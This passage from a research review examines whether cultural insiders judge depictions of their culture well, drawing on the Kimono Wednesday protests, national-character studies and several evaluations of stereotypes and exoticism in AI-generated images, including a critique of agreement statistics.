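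Counter-protesters, many of them Japanese or Japanese American, then came with their own signs, some reading "I am Japanese. I am not offended". Valk (2015), in *The “Kimono Wednesday” Protests*, quotes Jiro Usui, Japan's deputy consul general in Boston, as saying he did not quite understand the protesters' point. In Japanese American in Boston's *Part 1 Kimono Wednesdays Protest* (2015), a local blogger reported that most of the Japanese and Japanese Americans she or he had heard from opposed the protest, though a minority supported it. The count was informal, and the blogger had admitted in an earlier post that friends might not be a representative sample.

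Valk concludes that people who identify as Japanese have the most authority over what others may do with a kimono, and that the protesters talked over them by speaking for Asian Americans in general. That is convincing if the dispute was about permission to wear a kimono, but the protesters said it was about the United States. When asked why an event that Japan had welcomed was offensive in Boston, they answered that Japanese people in Japan do not face discrimination for being Japanese. Unlike a museum visitor in Nagoya, a Korean American in Boston might have reason to worry that strangers will treat her as a geisha, even if she has never worn a kimono.

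The Japanese counter-protesters were therefore more likely to know how Japanese people feel about foreigners in kimonos, and the protesters were more likely to know what it is like to be Asian in America. Neither group's experience could establish the protesters' larger claim that events like this one contribute to violence against Asian Americans. Valk considers that link debatable, and a woman who has been harassed cannot tell from the harassment whether a museum contributed to it.

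Two researchers, one recruiting "Asian" raters in Boston and the other Japanese raters in Kyoto, would probably have reported opposite results about the same robe, even though both could have called their raters insiders.

### Self-exoticism

One might explain away the Japanese reaction, and Gabr's, as self-exoticism, in which members of a culture adopt the exotic image that outsiders, in this case Westerners, have of it. Arif Dirlik, a historian of modern China, called a closely related process "self-orientalization".

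Dirlik (1996), in *Chinese History and the Question of Orientalism*, argues that Asians helped create Orientalism from the beginning, whereas Said had treated it as a European creation. In Dirlik's account, the image of the Orient came out of exchanges between European and Asian intellectuals in "contact zones". The West had more power in these exchanges, but Dirlik separates the question of who held power from the question of who made the image. He notes that Asian intellectuals of his own day were orientalizing themselves as their countries grew stronger, and he takes this as a sign of newly acquired power.

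The Confucian revival of the 1980s and 1990s illustrates the argument. Max Weber and other Western thinkers had described China as a Confucian society and blamed Confucianism for its failure to develop capitalism. When East Asian economies boomed, some Asian scholars and politicians credited Confucian values. They still assumed that one ancient tradition explains how a billion people behave. *Born in Translation* (Dirlik, 2015) extends the claim to the nation itself, arguing that "Zhongguo", the Chinese name for China, and much of the country's modern self-identification owe a good deal to the Western notion of "China".

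If Dirlik is right, no group of insiders has an image of its culture that is free of foreign influence, but that doesn't make their judgements worthless. A Chinese rater whose idea of Chinese tradition comes partly from Weber still knows what her colleagues wear to the office. The explanation can also be misused. If a critic counts insiders who object to a picture as witnesses and dismisses those who like it as self-exoticists, no insider's judgement can count against the critic. To use the term fairly, a critic needs evidence of why those insiders like the picture. The Cairo art dealer Sherwet Shafei supplied some when she credited the Orientalist painters with making her and others aware of the region's "essence and magic". Gabr's liking for street scenes may come as much from the streets he knows as from foreign influence, since he says that one can still see such scenes in Cairo.

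Tourism gives communities a simpler motive, because visitors pay for the image they came to see. Maasai dancers at the gate of a game reserve can sell a dance without believing that it represents their lives. Valk describes a thriving business in Kyoto, where Japanese as well as foreign tourists rent kimonos or dress up as geisha, although few people now wear a kimono from day to day. She cites Hiruta (2015), who suggests in *Stop Orientalism?* that Japanese enthusiasm for such services could count as self-Orientalizing, and who also asks whether Orientalism is always bad. Japanese customers may simply enjoy the clothes.

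This trade makes ratings harder to interpret. A photograph of a Kyoto temple street full of women in kimonos can be accurate because there are rental shops nearby. A local guide might call it representative while knowing that the women have rented the kimonos for the day. Sellers also have an interest in how such images are judged. Valk quotes an employee of a Kyoto textile centre who said that anyone could modify kimono styles "whenever and however they like", and cites a journalist's argument that the struggling kimono industry may need foreign buyers.

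### National character in 49 cultures

Anecdotes about collectors and protesters cannot show how often insiders are wrong about themselves. Measuring that requires many insiders and something to check their views against, and *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures* (Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues, *Science*, 2005) provides both.

Researchers asked 3,989 people, mostly college students, to describe the typical member of their own culture on 30 five-point scales, such as anxious to calm. Each scale matched one trait in a standard personality test. They then compared the answers with that test's results for actual individuals. In 47 of the cultures, 11,479 people had rated someone they knew well, and in 30 cultures, 25,732 people had rated themselves.

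The two sets of results hardly matched. The researchers first compared profiles within each culture, using a correlation where 1 means two profiles are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Correlations with acquaintances' ratings ranged from −0.57 in England to 0.40 in Poland, with a median of 0.00. The median correlation with self-ratings was −0.02. They then tested, for each trait, whether cultures that thought they were high in it actually scored high. The median of these 70 correlations was 0.04.

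Insiders also exaggerated what seemed distinctive about their own cultures, as exoticism does. German-speaking Swiss rated their typical compatriot 28 points higher on conscientiousness than Indonesians rated theirs, on a scale where 10 points is one standard deviation. When people rated acquaintances instead, the largest difference between any two cultures was 8 points.

These mistakes were systematic. Two raters from the same culture typically agreed only modestly (the median correlation was 0.17), but the averages of about 81 raters per culture were very stable, and men and women described their culture in nearly the same way. A large panel of insiders can thus precisely measure how people see their own nation, even if that view is inaccurate.

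Critics replied that the personality test might be at fault, because people may judge themselves against those around them. A Swiss woman who is late once a week might call herself unreliable because her friends are never late, while someone equally late in a less punctual country thinks herself normal. Self-ratings would then hide real differences between countries. Ratings by acquaintances would have the same problem, because acquaintances share the local standards. In 2008 the psychologists Steven Heine, Emma Buchtel and Ara Norenzayan tested this using indirect signs of conscientiousness, including the accuracy of public clocks and the speed of postal clerks. These signs correlated with people's beliefs about national character but not with the personality scores.

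Terracciano and colleagues had already argued that average scores were meaningful because historically related cultures, such as Germany and Austria, had similar profiles. Two of them, Jüri Allik and Anu Realo, later helped test the objection directly in a 2012 study led by René Mõttus. Participants in 21 countries rated the conscientiousness of 30 imaginary people described in short sketches. If standards differed, a Swiss reader should have judged the same sketch more harshly than a reader elsewhere. The ratings were similar in all the countries, and correcting for the small differences barely changed the countries' ranking. This is good evidence against the objection, at least for conscientiousness, but it doesn't explain the findings about clocks and postal clerks.

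Canadians' image of themselves is nearly the reverse of Americans' image of themselves, yet ratings of actual acquaintances in the two countries gave the same average profile, as *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* recounts. The stereotypes may come from public behaviour. In *National character stereotypes mirror language use*, a 2018 study of tweets, people rated the personality of imagined speakers from the words most typical of each country. The differences in these ratings correlated at 0.85 with those in the national stereotypes. Canadians may talk more agreeably than Americans without being more agreeable. There may also be little for a stereotype to get right, since Kajonius and Mac Giolla (2017), in *Personality traits across countries*, found only small differences among 22 countries.

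Insiders can judge typical clothing more easily than typical character. A student in Jakarta can see what people wear on the bus, but she cannot observe the average conscientiousness of Indonesians. The 2005 results are therefore a much bigger problem for a researcher who asks insiders whether a picture captures their culture than for one who asks whether people dress that way at work.

### Merton and Matthes on who is an insider

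A similar dispute arose in American universities, where some scholars argued that only Black researchers could properly study Black society. In *Insiders and Outsiders*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1972) calls the general form of this claim the Insider doctrine. According to this doctrine, members of a group have special access to knowledge about it that others cannot get because of their position in society. According to the opposing Outsider doctrine, strangers judge better because they are detached.

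Merton rejects both because nobody belongs to just one group. Each person has a nationality, class, sex, age, religion and other social positions, and so is an insider in some respects and an outsider in others. Gabr shares a nationality with the street traders in his paintings, but he lives in a vast house in a fashionable district of Cairo and runs an investment group. A French trader might understand some things about their day better than he does. Merton therefore expects knowledge to come from exchange between insiders and outsiders. This is a reason to have raters explain their scores to each other, in addition to averaging the scores.

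The philosopher Erich Hatala Matthes argues in *Cultural Appropriation Without Cultural Essentialism?* (2016) that separating insiders from outsiders can itself do harm. He defends people who object when artists from a dominant culture borrow from a marginalised one, arguing that such borrowing can make audiences less willing to believe members of the marginalised group about their own lives. But the objection depends on calling someone an outsider, which requires criteria of membership. These criteria tend to present a culture as uniform and fixed, a mistake known as essentialism, and they exclude people who don't fit. Matthes's example is Adrienne Keene, a scholar of Native American ancestry whose membership people both inside and outside Native communities have questioned because of her skin colour and upbringing. Once others doubt that she belongs, they may also discount what she says,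 which is the harm the critics of borrowing wanted to prevent.

Matthes finds no fully satisfactory definition of cultural membership. A loose list of typical traits turns into a list of stereotypes. Self-identification would count even a New Age enthusiast who feels Native American and sells the ceremonies. Requiring a shared upbringing leaves out people who were separated from the culture by adoption or migration and later returned to it. He proposes that in most cases we stop sorting individuals and address the social inequality that makes some groups less believed. He admits that this has a drawback. Nobody can explain why it is wrong to reveal a group's secret ritual to non-members without saying who the non-members are.

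A rating study cannot follow that advice, because it has to compare two groups. But it can draw a more modest line between them than the one Matthes worries about. The philosopher Suzy Killmister suggests that the right test of membership depends on what is at stake. Matthes thinks this fails for appropriation, because one must already know who the outsiders are to identify the harm. A study of what people in Lagos wear to work avoids this circularity. The researcher can recruit people who have worked in Lagos for the past few years without deciding who is truly Nigerian. To study how a picture affects the way strangers treat people, she should recruit those whom strangers take for members of the depicted culture, which in Boston would have included Korean Americans.

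Matthes also warns that audiences can believe a member of a marginalised group too readily, treating one person as speaking for the whole group. Studies with two or three raters per country make this mistake more likely.

### What insiders are well placed to judge

Insiders have the clearest advantage in judging images of ordinary life, which outsiders seldom see or photograph. Someone who cooks in a Mexican kitchen every day knows that a sombrero is odd there. The advantage shrinks with distance in place or time. A banker in Mexico City may know little about a village in Oaxaca, and no one can judge a scene from the 1880s from memory.

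People who live with the consequences of an image also know things that visitors don't, such as which jokes it revives. Irish participants living abroad objected more strongly to the pictures of Guinness, which suggests that emigrants may know more about these consequences than residents of the depicted country do. But people can report how others treat them more confidently than they can say which picture caused that treatment.

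Insiders are least reliable when a question invites them to speak for their country. They may then agree on a description of the country they are proud of, advertise or learned about at school. A researcher can lower this risk by asking when and where the rater last saw someone dressed this way, and what the person was doing. A Kyoto resident's answer of "yesterday, outside the rental shop" gives the researcher more information than a score of 5 for representativeness.

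## Workshops and interviews about AI-generated images

Several research teams have shown people AI-generated images of their own culture and asked them to explain what was wrong with the images. These explanations help because scores alone don't show what raters object to. Someone who gives the image of the Mexican cook a low score could be objecting to his hat, his face or his soup.

### "Tourist's photos" of South Asia

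For *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Rida Qadri and three colleagues at Google Research recruited 36 people, of whom 15 identified with Pakistan, 13 with India and 8 with Bangladesh. They accepted members of the diaspora but turned away people who knew a country only as tourists. They advertised partly on mailing lists for South Asian studies and computing research, and 17 participants were academics. Another nine worked in museums, the arts and similar fields.

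Each participant attended two 90-minute discussions with people from the same country. In the first, they talked about good and bad portrayals in the media. They then suggested prompts, which the researchers used to build a list of 120. Each prompt was given to two of four models (DALL-E, Stable Diffusion, and Google's Imagen and Parti). In the second discussion, each participant reviewed four images for each of four or five prompts.

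Some complaints were that the models did not recognise certain subjects, such as Heer Ranjha. Others were that the models replaced a smaller culture with a dominant one. For example, a prompt for Bangladesh's Language Day, which honours people killed while demanding recognition of Bengali, produced images with Hindi writing. The remaining complaints were about clichés, which the researchers sorted into South Asia as poor, South Asia as exotic, Muslims as always religious, and Dalits, whom the caste system ranks lowest, as powerless. One Indian participant said the images felt like "tourist's photos".

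The evidence for the exotic cliché is uneven. Several participants objected to the gaudy colours in images from one prompt, but the prompt was for a painting of "Queer South Asia" with symbols of South Asia and queer culture. Since the best-known symbol of queer culture is a rainbow flag, bright colours were a reasonable response. The clothing is better evidence. In images of a political protest in Pakistan, every man wore shalwar kameez and most wore prayer caps, although Western clothes are common among Pakistani men. Participants did not object to headscarves in pictures of Eid, a religious festival, but they did object to seeing them everywhere else.

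The participants' backgrounds probably influenced what they said. One of them wondered whether a model would give an "Orientalist" rendering, a term more common in academia than in everyday speech. Academics may well have read Said, so when they find Orientalism in an image, their agreement with art historians is not entirely independent.

What people noticed also depended on their caste and nationality. A Dalit academic pointed out that images of Dalit daily life showed dirt and hardship but none of the community's songs or dances. Participants from other castes did not mention this. Pakistanis and Bangladeshis remarked on how Indian the "South Asian" images looked, while the Indian groups said less about this. A panel of Indian raters could therefore approve an image that a Bangladeshi would reject.

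Participants described how people had misunderstood their cultures. People abroad often ask one Indian woman whether her country is full of slums, as in the film *Slumdog Millionaire*. A Bangladeshi participant grew up telling people "I'm not Indian". Films and ignorance caused these misunderstandings, and the participants feared that generated images would make them more common. The study provides no evidence that the images have done so.

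### From sarees to a definition of exoticism

Ghosh and colleagues proposed exoticism as a separate harm of image models in their 2024 study of Indian users. They recruited 25 people through their own social networks and public notices, and randomly assigned them to five groups of five, which met between October and December 2023. Participants wrote down prompts, and the researchers ran the most common ones through Stable Diffusion 2.1 in front of them, generating four images at a time. For each set, the researchers asked an open question, then asked whether participants would show the images to non-Indians as a good representation of India.

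Participants could also propose follow-up prompts, which let them test their complaints. In images of a middle-class Indian family, many of the men wore Western clothes and all the women wore sarees. A prompt for Indian people in Western attire still produced mostly sarees on the women. A prompt for Indian people in suits produced jackets, almost all of them on men. A prompt for women in suits produced only sarees. One participant asked whether "they" lacked "the concept of women wearing shirts and pants".

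The prompt "Indian woman" produced images of women whom participants recognised as villagers. This did not bother them much, because most Indians live in the countryside. But a prompt for a woman from South Bombay, one of the richest districts in the country, produced nearly the same women. Images of Indians in America showed grassland and Indian-looking buildings.

The complaint about colour was subtler. One participant found the stalls in a picture of an Indian market plausible but the whole scene "too colorful". Another had seen markets brightly decorated in the evenings, "but not as colorful as these images are".

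The researchers analysed the discussions using grounded theory, which builds concepts from what participants say rather than starting with a hypothesis. They labelled the transcripts line by line, then grouped the labels into themes. They placed sarees, rural backdrops and bright colours under exoticism, which they defined as "overamplification or overrepresentation of specific features or qualities of a culture" in broad depictions of it, often at the expense of accurate detail.

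The participants quoted by Ghosh and colleagues call the images stereotyped, outdated and demeaning. "Exoticism" was the researchers' word, and they knew its history, since they cite Said and the film director Satyajit Ray, who complained of "the false-exotic" in 1958. Participants used "stereotype" for both the sarees and the colours, but their remarks about the market give the best reason for a new term. They said that Indian markets are colourful but objected to how much colour the images showed, and the word "stereotype" does not express that objection.

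The images that did not match the prompt are weaker evidence of exoticism than they seem, because Stable Diffusion 2.1 often left out parts of a prompt, whatever the subject. If a request for Scottish people in America had also produced the Highlands, the problem would have been a general defect in the software. The participants could not tell whether it was, because they saw no images of other countries. A follow-up study by Ghosh and others covered 13 countries, which made such comparisons possible.

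The definition also omits the consumer, whom art historians consider essential. It would apply to a model that put every Swiss person beside a recycling bin, although hardly anyone finds Swiss recycling alluring. Omitting the consumer makes exoticism easier to measure, because a researcher can count bins or sarees without asking what anyone desires. But the definition also covers images of poverty. Ghosh and colleagues count the village women of South Bombay as exoticism, whereas the 2023 study listed poverty and exoticism as separate clichés. According to Staszak, viewers want a mild and pleasant strangeness, so a saree could satisfy them but a slum would not. A test based on the 2024 definition would therefore count some images as exotic even though nobody finds them attractive.

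### When the faces look too Western

Insiders may also dislike an image because it looks too Western. For *Imagining the Far East*, Lan, An and colleagues (2025) recruited 20 Chinese, 9 Korean and 7 Japanese participants through social media and referrals. All identified as East Asian and lived mainly in East Asia. Their average age was 23, all had a university education, and 25 of the 36 were women. In individual sessions in China, they used DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3 to generate images of "an attractive East Asian woman", choosing their own prompts. They then went through their images with an interviewer and said whether they saw any bias and why.

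The sessions produced 675 images. Two researchers sorted the complaints into 18 perceived biases, which they arranged in four groups:

| Group | Reports | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Westernisation | 144 | heavy make-up, sharp cheekbones, broad smiles |
| Sexualisation and feminisation | 64 | revealing clothes, doll-like skin, dull eyes |
| Overuse or misuse of cultural symbols | 63 | traditional dress, mixed-up cultures |
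| Racial stereotype | 13 | slanted eyes |

Only 25 reports were about ancient or exotic costumes and settings. In one, a Japanese participant's picture of a mother playing with her children showed the mother in a kimono. The participant remarked that "mothers generally do not wear kimonos to parks". A Chinese participant asked Midjourney for modern clothes and still got ancient ones. Many of the other reports about cultural symbols were about mix-ups between neighbouring cultures, such as a Japanese woman in Chinese hanfu.

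About half of all the complaints, then, were about something that looks like the opposite of exoticism. The two may be related. Van Loo gave his sultana the features of Madame de Pompadour, and a portrait of a Western-looking person in a kimono would similarly combine a Western face with foreign dress. Lan and colleagues do not report how often both complaints arose about the same image. Either way, insiders could give a portrait in a kimono a low rating because of the facial features.

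The word "attractive" also invited participants to compare the images with an ideal. Participants reported fifteen times that the skin was too tanned and twelve times that it was too much like porcelain. They objected to double eyelids as Western and to narrow, upturned eyes as racist, although both are found in East Asia. One Chinese participant rejected an attractive face for its "Southeast Asian style". Such remarks reveal a local standard of beauty but do not show that the image misrepresents East Asian women.

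Participants also rated their satisfaction with each model from 0 to 100. Midjourney drew the most complaints about cultural symbols but had the highest average, 72, compared with 63 for DALL-E and 52 for Stable Diffusion, which many disliked for its revealing clothes. These insiders objected to Midjourney's costumes but still preferred the model, so a study that collected only overall ratings might have missed their objections.

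### The case for thick evaluation

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* that scores alone cannot capture how people judge images of their culture. They borrow the term "thick" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used the example of a wink. Saying that someone closed one eye is a thin description, which becomes thick with an explanation of whether it was a signal to a friend. Similarly, a thick evaluation of an image would go beyond checking that a woman is wearing a sari and cover what the sari suggests about her to people who know the place.

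The argument draws on workshops with 37 people (11 in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India). Local partners recruited them, looking for a mix of people across differences that mattered locally, such as religion, region and gender. Working alone, participants wrote prompts about their own cultures and commented on the resulting images. They then joined a four-hour workshop, held in person in Sri Lanka and Pakistan and online in India. The researchers left "good representation" for participants to define.

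The researchers drew five dimensions from the comments, including incorrectness, specificity, coherence and connotation. Incorrectness is the simplest, since an image of Colombo's Lotus Tower either matches the tower's shape or doesn't. Specificity is whether a detail belongs to the right subculture, as when an Indian participant distinguished a Marathi sari from a northern one. Coherence is whether the parts of an image belong together. A Pakistani woman noticed women wearing jewellery at a press club, where women usually go to protest, "looking like they are here for a picnic". Connotation is what an image implies. Another Pakistani participant objected that every man had a beard, which he took as a sign of how foreigners see Pakistan. Checking only whether each object is correct would miss the problems with the jewellery and the beards.

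The fifth dimension, missingness, poses a problem for using insiders to detect exoticism. One Sri Lankan said the images lacked ordinary things such as post offices and railway stations, while another wanted more national symbols, including the Naa tree, the Bo tree and the national bird. A model that followed the second suggestion would fill its pictures with emblems, and some insiders would presumably rate the pictures higher because of them.

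The strongest support for thick evaluation comes from an argument in the Pakistani workshop about images of women in traditional clothes. One woman defended the images, saying that a picture should represent the culture and not a small minority of women. A man replied that all the pictures showed the same culture, and that one in four could show a woman from "a modern society". The woman had earlier said she would not expect to see a crop top in a picture of a bazaar, "even though that is very me", so she was defending images that left out women who dress like her.

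The two disagreed about what a picture of a Pakistani woman is for, and apparently not about what Pakistani women wear. Scores would have recorded the disagreement but not the reason for it, and recruiting a hundred more raters would only measure the disagreement more precisely.

Participants in the same workshop discussed whether AI should "wash away our sins" by leaving out electricity poles. One said ambassadors would want spotless pictures, while she and the others wanted the poles and the stray cats. A Pakistani rater might therefore score a street scene differently depending on whether she imagined it in an embassy or on a friend's phone.

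### Repeating, comparing and scaling a discussion

A developer cannot easily use a four-hour conversation to check whether a new model is better than the last one. Participants in the thick-evaluation study wrote their own prompts, so the researchers cannot directly compare the results from Pakistan and Sri Lanka. People in a discussion also influence each other. Once one person complains about beards, the others start noticing them too, so eleven people in a room do not provide eleven independent judgements. One Sri Lankan participant welcomed this effect, predicting that next time they would all have "a more keen eye". But it is a drawback for measurement, because the group might judge the same images more harshly at a second meeting.

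Qadri and colleagues concede that their method is hard to scale or generalise. They argue that this is partly because social worlds differ too much for one standard to fit them all. That is a reason to distrust a single global score, but it doesn't help someone choose between two models. They would still keep scores, and suggest thin methods for facts such as the shape of a tower and thick methods for social meaning.

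Scores are not always repeatable either. Kiden and colleagues cite earlier research that found human evaluation of culture often unreliable. In the discussions, however, participants in the 2023, 2024 and 2025 South Asian studies all made similar complaints about women in traditional dress and scenes that looked decades old. This agreement is encouraging, though Qadri led two of the three studies and all three invited criticism.

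Some researchers consult a community once and reuse the result. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) turns interviews into written criteria. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, each disability organisation first assembled 400 photographs showing how its members wished to appear. For each community, the researchers then trained an automatic scorer on up to 300 ratings from the organisation's lead. These methods save work but reflect a community's opinion only at the time it was collected.

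As a simpler compromise, participants could score images alone, discuss them, and score them again. If the average fell from 4 to 2 after somebody mentioned the beards, that would show that insiders recognise the problem but do not notice it on their own. Participants in the thick-evaluation study already commented on images before they met, so adding two scores would take only minutes.

### What an outsider could have seen

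None of these studies showed the images to outsiders, so they do not show whether insiders and outsiders would rate them differently. South Asian participants in both of Qadri's studies expected outsiders to miss the errors. A Pakistani man said he would likewise judge pictures of Africa by the biased view he already had. The participants' expectation about outsiders is reasonable, but it is still a guess.

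Outsiders could probably also spot the errors in some of the images in Ghosh and colleagues' study. Anyone can see that a woman in a saree is not wearing a suit, or that a field with Indian buildings does not look much like America. A rater in Ohio who knew the prompts would mark these images down too, so the gap between insider and outsider ratings would be small in some of the most blatant cases.

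Other errors take expert knowledge to notice. The generated images of Indian dance seemed to show Odissi, a classical form from eastern India, but the dancers wore ornaments above the forehead, whereas Odissi headgear sits near the back of the head. Most outsiders would miss this, just as they would accept the Bavarian lederhosen as Swiss, so a gap between insider and outsider ratings of such images could come from ignorance alone.

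The market is a more promising case. An outsider who has seen many bright pictures of India has little reason to doubt the neon greens and pinks, while an insider knows roughly how bright a market is. Researchers could compare the groups more precisely by showing both the same market at several levels of colour intensity and asking which looks most typical. If outsiders consistently chose a brighter version than insiders, the difference would measure the exaggeration.

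### Newer models and how common the problem is

The models in these studies date from 2022 to 2024, and developers have since replaced them. Even for those models, the studies do not show how common exoticism was. *AI's Regimes of Representation* explicitly leaves that question out, and four pictures of a market are too few to answer it. Participants in Lan and colleagues' audit found 43.7% of their images satisfactory, but they often revised a prompt several times before they liked the result, so the figure depends partly on how many times they were willing to revise.

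Later work suggests that the emphasis on costume persists. *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* (2025) compared images of Eastern and Western subjects from Midjourney, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and Google's Nano Banana. Images of Eastern women scored higher than those of Western women for cultural symbols (3.90 against 2.43) and lower for modernity (2.40 against 3.12). The overall difference between East and West was largest in Midjourney, the model that had drawn the most complaints about cultural symbols from East Asian users. Some of this difference may be accurate, since traditional dress is more common in some countries. But the complaints about excessive clothing in Kiden and colleagues' workshops came from insiders viewing Gemini images.

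Newer models follow instructions much more closely, so a request for Indian women in suits is less likely to return only sarees. This helps users who know what to ask for, but someone who has never been to India and types only "an Indian woman" still gets the model's default image and may not notice anything to correct.

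## Rating studies that ask insiders only

Interviews can explain a complaint about an image, but they don't show how many images provoke it. In 2025, three research teams tried to count by having people rate generated pictures of their own countries, and their results differ widely. Kiden and colleagues found stereotypes in nearly 75% of images. In *CulturalFrames* the share was between 10% and 16%, depending on the model. Raters in *CuRe* used a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("a lot") and gave averages of about 2 or lower. The teams tested different models, but differences in the kinds of picture they asked for and the wording of their questions probably matter more.

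### Eight small groups and 312 images

Kiden and colleagues originally planned a standard checklist. Experts at their online workshops warned them against a universal test, so they designed a procedure that a small group can carry out on its own country:

1. Each evaluator writes a short statement about their age, background and membership of the culture.
2. The organisers choose prompts that every group will use, changing only the name of the place or nationality.
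3. The evaluators write down what they think the images should and should not include.
4. They generate at least three images from each prompt.
5. Each evaluator scores every image on a spreadsheet and notes the reasons.
6. The group discusses the results.

Writing down expectations first makes it harder for raters to invent a requirement after seeing that an image fails it. It may also raise the count of stereotypes, because someone who has just listed what a picture of Ireland should not include has probably listed leprechauns and will be quick to spot one.

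The team tried the procedure on Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. They used 13 prompts per country and generated three Gemini images per prompt, for a total of 312 images. Each country had about three raters. Team members rated the images of their own countries, as did 16 evaluators from outside the team (13 women and 3 men, aged 21 to 57), whom the researchers recruited because they were easy to reach. The researchers stated that some of them think the risks of image models outweigh the benefits, so roughly a third of the ratings came from a team with a possible motive to look for faults.

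Raters also considered about half of the stereotyped images demeaning. Birthday parties did worst, while breakfasts did much better, with 15% rated demeaning. The Irish birthday parties included leprechaun hats, shamrocks and national flags, and one evaluator guessed that the model had treated the request as "an Irish-themed birthday party". The prompt didn't call for national symbols, so this is as clear a case of exoticism as any in the study, even though Ireland is in Western Europe.

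Five groups of evaluators (Mexican, Nigerian, Pakistani, Kazakh and Ugandan) complained of overdone clothing. A Mexican evaluator wrote that "people simply don't wear this kind of clothes in real life". A Ugandan called the kitenge, a printed African fabric, "overly exaggerated" for her country.

The 75% figure is not a rate for ordinary requests, because several of the 13 prompts asked for something traditional or emblematic, including a "traditional celebration", a "traditional medical practice", a landmark and a mythical figure. A model that answers such a prompt with costume and ornament has done roughly what the user wanted. The prompts for a person, a breakfast or a birthday party are a fairer test of exoticism.

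In the later stages of the work, similar prompts entered within a short time produced suspiciously similar images, even for different users. The researchers suspected that Gemini was reusing parts of its recent work to save computation, but they could not check this. If they were right, three pictures of a Ugandan in the same fabric may provide little more evidence than one. Since repetition is one of the main signs of exoticism, a study that counts it should leave time between requests or use a model that runs on the researchers' own computers.

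### Reading the agreement scores

Krippendorff's alpha for the question about stereotypes was 1.00 in the Swiss group, −0.06 in the South Korean group and −0.35 in the Nigerian group. Only the Nigerian figure can safely be read at face value, as strong disagreement. The Swiss figure may not mean perfect agreement, and the South Korean figure may not mean slight disagreement.

Every Swiss rater found a stereotype in every image, so the observed disagreement was 0. The disagreement expected by chance was also 0, because any two answers drawn at random would both be yes. Alpha depends on dividing observed by expected disagreement, and 0 ÷ 0 is undefined, so the alpha of 1.00 is a convention.

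If just one of the group's 117 answers had been no, alpha would have dropped from 1 to 0, as in the earlier example of two raters who differed on only one image.

Alpha measures whether raters agree on which images are stereotyped and which are not, but the Swiss raters marked every image as stereotyped. Their alpha of 1.00 for demeaning content has the same problem, because they marked no image as demeaning. The percentages (100% stereotyped, 0% demeaning) are more informative.

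The South Korean figure is ambiguous. If three raters all said yes to 31 images, and two of them said yes to each of the other eight, alpha would be −0.06 even though they were unanimous on four images in five. Raters answering at random would also tend to score near 0.

With three raters and 39 images, however, alpha can fall to −0.35 only if the raters split on at least about four in five images, so the Nigerians really did disagree about what was stereotyped. Alpha cannot show whether the same person was always in the minority, as would happen if one of them understood the word differently.

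Agreement also depended on the question. The Irish group's alpha was 0.73 on whether an image reflected real life but 0.01 on whether it contained stereotypes. The Irish and Pakistani groups, each made up of women of similar age, had the highest average agreement of the eight groups. Kiden and colleagues concluded that similar people agree more. A researcher could therefore raise alpha by recruiting raters who resemble one another, but would then miss what other members of the culture would have noticed.

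### Ten countries with scenes written in advance

*CulturalFrames* had far more raters, at least 25 for each of its ten countries: Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. To count as an insider, a rater had to be a national of the country who was born there, spent most of their childhood there and still lived there. The researchers dropped the residence requirement for China because they could not find enough people.

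The prompts came from the Cultural Atlas, an educational website that explains the customs of Australia's migrant communities. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned statements from the site into short scenes about greetings, etiquette, family, religion and special dates, such as a Polish family passing round a plate of pierogi. Three people who knew the culture checked each scene, and the researchers kept the 983 that at least two approved. Four models (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Flux, Google's Imagen 3 and OpenAI's GPT-Image) produced 3,637 images, and three raters judged each one.

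These prompts may explain much of the low stereotype rate. A Pole is unlikely to blame the model for a cliché when the user asked for dumplings. About a third of the scenes concerned special dates, when people in many countries wear traditional dress. By contrast, with a prompt such as "a person in Nigeria", the details that make the person look Nigerian come from the model.

Each rater also saw only one image per prompt from each model, which the researchers acknowledge makes stereotypes harder to identify. To check whether single images were misleading, they generated four images for each of 20 prompts that had already drawn complaints. In every case, at least three of the four had the same fault. This suggests that errors such as worshippers keeping their shoes on in a Hindu temple were not flukes of a single image, but the check does not cover stereotypes that raters would notice only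 through repetition, such as a costume that keeps reappearing.

Alpha was 0.32 for how well the image matched the prompt, 0.28 for image quality and 0.36 for the overall score. *CulturalFrames* gives no alpha for stereotypes, so the rate of 10% to 16% is hard to interpret. If it is an average over all answers, a rate of 12% could mean that all three raters objected to 12% of the images, or that one rater objected to 36% of them and the other two objected to none.

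The raters' comments suggest that some of their disagreement was about the scale rather than the picture. Two Poles wrote that the dumplings in one image were not pierogi, but one gave the image 0 for matching the prompt and the other gave it 0.5. Other raters objected to different things in the same picture. One Indian thought the Sikh children in an image of an Indian classroom looked foreign, while another said that Sikh girls don't wear turbans.

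### Three hundred objects from 64 countries

*CuRe* covers more countries but has few raters for each item. It uses 300 items from the online media library Wikimedia Commons, 50 each from architecture, art, celebrations, fashion, food and famous people. Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux each generated an image of every item, and three Prolific workers with the relevant nationality judged each image, for a total of 2,700 surveys.

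Nationality is a looser rule than the one in *CulturalFrames*, because it admits people who left their country long ago. The survey therefore also asked workers whether they identified with the cultures of their country of nationality and their country of residence. More identified with the culture of their country of nationality, especially among Africans, Asians and South Americans, which the researchers took as a sign that many were immigrants. The survey also asked whether workers had already heard of the object, which is useful because an Indonesian may not know every Indonesian pastry.

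For items from the Global South, a common label for poorer and middle-income countries, the average stereotype rating fell from 2.02 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest model, to 1.91 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 1.82 with Flux. For the Global North, it rose from 1.65 with the oldest model to 1.86 with Flux. The researchers suggest that better models may fall back on stereotypes when a prompt gives only a name. Alternatively, the oldest model may have drawn some things too badly for anyone to recognise a cliché. In one example in *CuRe*, a request for banku, a Ghanaian dumpling, produced a bank, which a Ghanaian would call wrong but would have no reason to call stereotyped.

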